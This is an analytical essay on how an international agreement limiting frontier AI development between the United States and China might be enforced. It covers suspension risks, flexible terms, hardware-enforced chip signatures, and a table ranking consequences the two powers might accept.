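The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more permissive scheme called Plan A in July 2026. As *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would jointly track 98.5 percent of AI chips at audited sites. Development would continue quickly under this monitoring into the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade once models matched human geniuses, to leave time for safety research. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two sides would still have to trust each other's declarations,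 the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He also notes that near-complete monitoring would have to be in place within about three years, although developers have not started on some of the essential technology.

Other proposals concern who would enforce an agreement. MIRI has argued that an agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition of middle powers that would deter everyone, including the superpowers. But the United States or China could pressure the members one at a time, and the first to give in would probably get the best terms.

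### Why a short suspension could do lasting damage

None of these drafts contains an ordinary escape clause. A government that raises a tariff during a suspension can lower it again afterward, but a government that used the suspension to train a more advanced model would still have the model. It could copy and hide the files, its engineers would remember what they had learned, and the model might help design its successors.

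Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Suppose a limit stopped AI development in both countries, and one of them suspended it for a year and developed AI at the normal pace. China would go from seven months behind to five months ahead, while the United States would extend its lead to 19 months. No fee could easily make up for such a change. In the earlier example of an escape fee, the most a state would pay also fell well short of a lasting harm.

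The prospect of a suspension could also start a race before anyone used the clause. Suppose each power values continued restraint by both at 50. Suspending first is worth 20, and being caught out by the other's suspension costs 100. If a power thinks its rival will suspend with probability p, it will wait only if

50(1 − p) − 100p ≥ 20, so p ≤ 0.2.

Both powers do best if neither suspends the agreement, but each would rather suspend first if it thinks the chance of the other suspending is greater than one in five. Each also knows its rival is making the same calculation, so even a mild suspicion could grow.

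How much of this applies to AI depends on how long leads last. If a rival could close the gap within months by copying published methods and training on the leader's outputs, a suspension would do limited harm. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a lead of a few months could be decisive. Nobody can yet rule that out, so a cautious government has reason enough to refuse the clause.

### Flexibility that keeps the balance

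Drafters can instead choose flexible terms that change both sides' duties together. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Either power could therefore stop a tighter limit from lasting beyond 30 days, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol can outvote a reluctant member.

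The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Like the Montreal Protocol's essential-use exemptions, these require a state to get approval before it exceeds the limit. They could relieve some economic pressure without helping anyone build a stronger general model, provided the examiners could distinguish the exempt uses from work on general models.

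Pausing the agreement's limits for every party at once would weaken the incentive to go first. If one power's suspension immediately released the other, a power might gain only 5 by going first and lose only 10 by going second. In the example, each power would then wait unless it thought the chance of a suspension was above 75 percent. But the pause would protect only the balance between the two powers. Both would be developing dangerous models again, and the one already ahead might welcome the release.

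States could also take on duties in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with a joint pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. States would then add secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and would accept binding limits only after that. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, though they have not made the first-stage pledge. Governments commit to less at the start under this approach, but Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread more widely during the delay. Once dangerous models exist, an agreement would also have to control who runs them.

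The most radical option is to build enforcement into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor to AI chips, which could enforce agreed rules. A chip might run a task only with a valid digital signature from a verifier. If it needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could stop a forbidden run by not signing. Major powers disabled the WTO's appeals court and hampered the Iran sanctions by refusing to cooperate, but under this design a refusal would make the penalty take effect.

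The same feature would let either government shut down the other's AI services in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Drafters could reduce that risk by requiring signatures only for large training runs, not everyday use. The technology is also not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates signed approval of each task as moderately feasible within two to five years. Such approval would require mass production of new hardware, and the verifier might need to see a developer's algorithms to know what it was approving.

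### Which consequences the two powers might accept

The table ranks six consequences by how automatic the United States and China would probably let them be, most automatic first. The ranking is an inference from older treaties and current policy, and neither government has stated such positions.

| Consequence | Most automatic form they might accept | United States | China | What would change this estimate |
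| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data sharing | Extra records due within days of an alert | Likely, without model files or algorithms | Likely for civilian sites | Proof that one side had hidden an incident |
| Consultation | A meeting by a fixed deadline | Likely | Likely, but it might not answer in a crisis | How both behave after the first real alert |
| Inspection | Scheduled visits to declared data centres | Possible if reciprocal | Possible, but later | Ways to check chip use without exposing code |
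| Loss of chip supply | Deliveries that stop while a breach continues | Possible for chips sold to China, unlikely for its own | Unlikely unless it gains chips it cannot otherwise get | Competitive Chinese chips; locks that both sides trust |
| Penalties | Release of the other side from the matching duty | Likely | Likely | A wider bargain that makes fines or tariffs worth accepting |
| Force | None | Would refuse | Would refuse | Perhaps a shared catastrophe, and then mainly against third countries |

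Data sharing comes first because New START made it routine between rivals and because the incident channel is already a step toward it. That channel is still very limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain an exchange of technical practices rather than an arms control negotiation. An automatic duty to send more records after an alert would go further than they recommend, but it would place little burden on either government unless it had something to hide.

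Arms control treaties often set up standing commissions to discuss suspected breaches. A duty to meet can be fully automatic because it does not commit either side to an outcome. Both powers are already moving towards more contact, and at the September summit they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, the Associated Press reported. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two sides to use their dialogue to discuss slowing frontier AI development, though it did not expect the dialogue to produce a treaty.

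Inspection is harder because data centres hold commercial and military secrets as well as evidence of compliance. The United States and Russia have let each other's inspectors into nuclear bases. China has less experience with such inspections, though *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that it accepts international inspections of civilian nuclear power. The same article warns that uneven enforcement within China could undermine a strict AI treaty, so some provinces might not comply even if Beijing promised to. Both governments would probably exclude military sites, as the United States has done in nuclear inspections.

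Cutting off chips would hurt China much more than the United States. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. The United States can put pressure on all three companies, so it might gladly accept an automatic cut-off of China's supply. China would have little reason to agree, and it can retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths.

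A better offer might be to sell China chips every month for as long as it complied. China would risk losing only a benefit the agreement had given it, and would not have to rely on a promise of rewards years later. *Treaty-Following AI* lists continuing to enforce promises to share AI's benefits among the main obstacles to such agreements. But the United States currently treats its chip controls as a matter of national security and might not want to bargain them away.

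Both powers accepted limited trade retaliation under the WTO, but neither is likely to let foreign officials fine it over a technology that it considers vital to its security. Each would more readily accept that its own breach frees the other from the same duty, since it would expect the other to stop complying anyway. International law already allows something similar after a serious breach, and a treaty could make the release immediate. Whether this deters cheating depends on how much each power values the other's restraint. If the release is used, other countries would again face a race between the two.

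Automatic force is the least plausible enforcement term. Even the MIRI draft only permits force rather than requiring it, and neither power would promise in advance not to retaliate for an attack on its own data centres. The two might agree more easily to act together against a smaller country, just as the permanent members of the Security Council accepted automatic sanctions on Iran that they would never have accepted against themselves.
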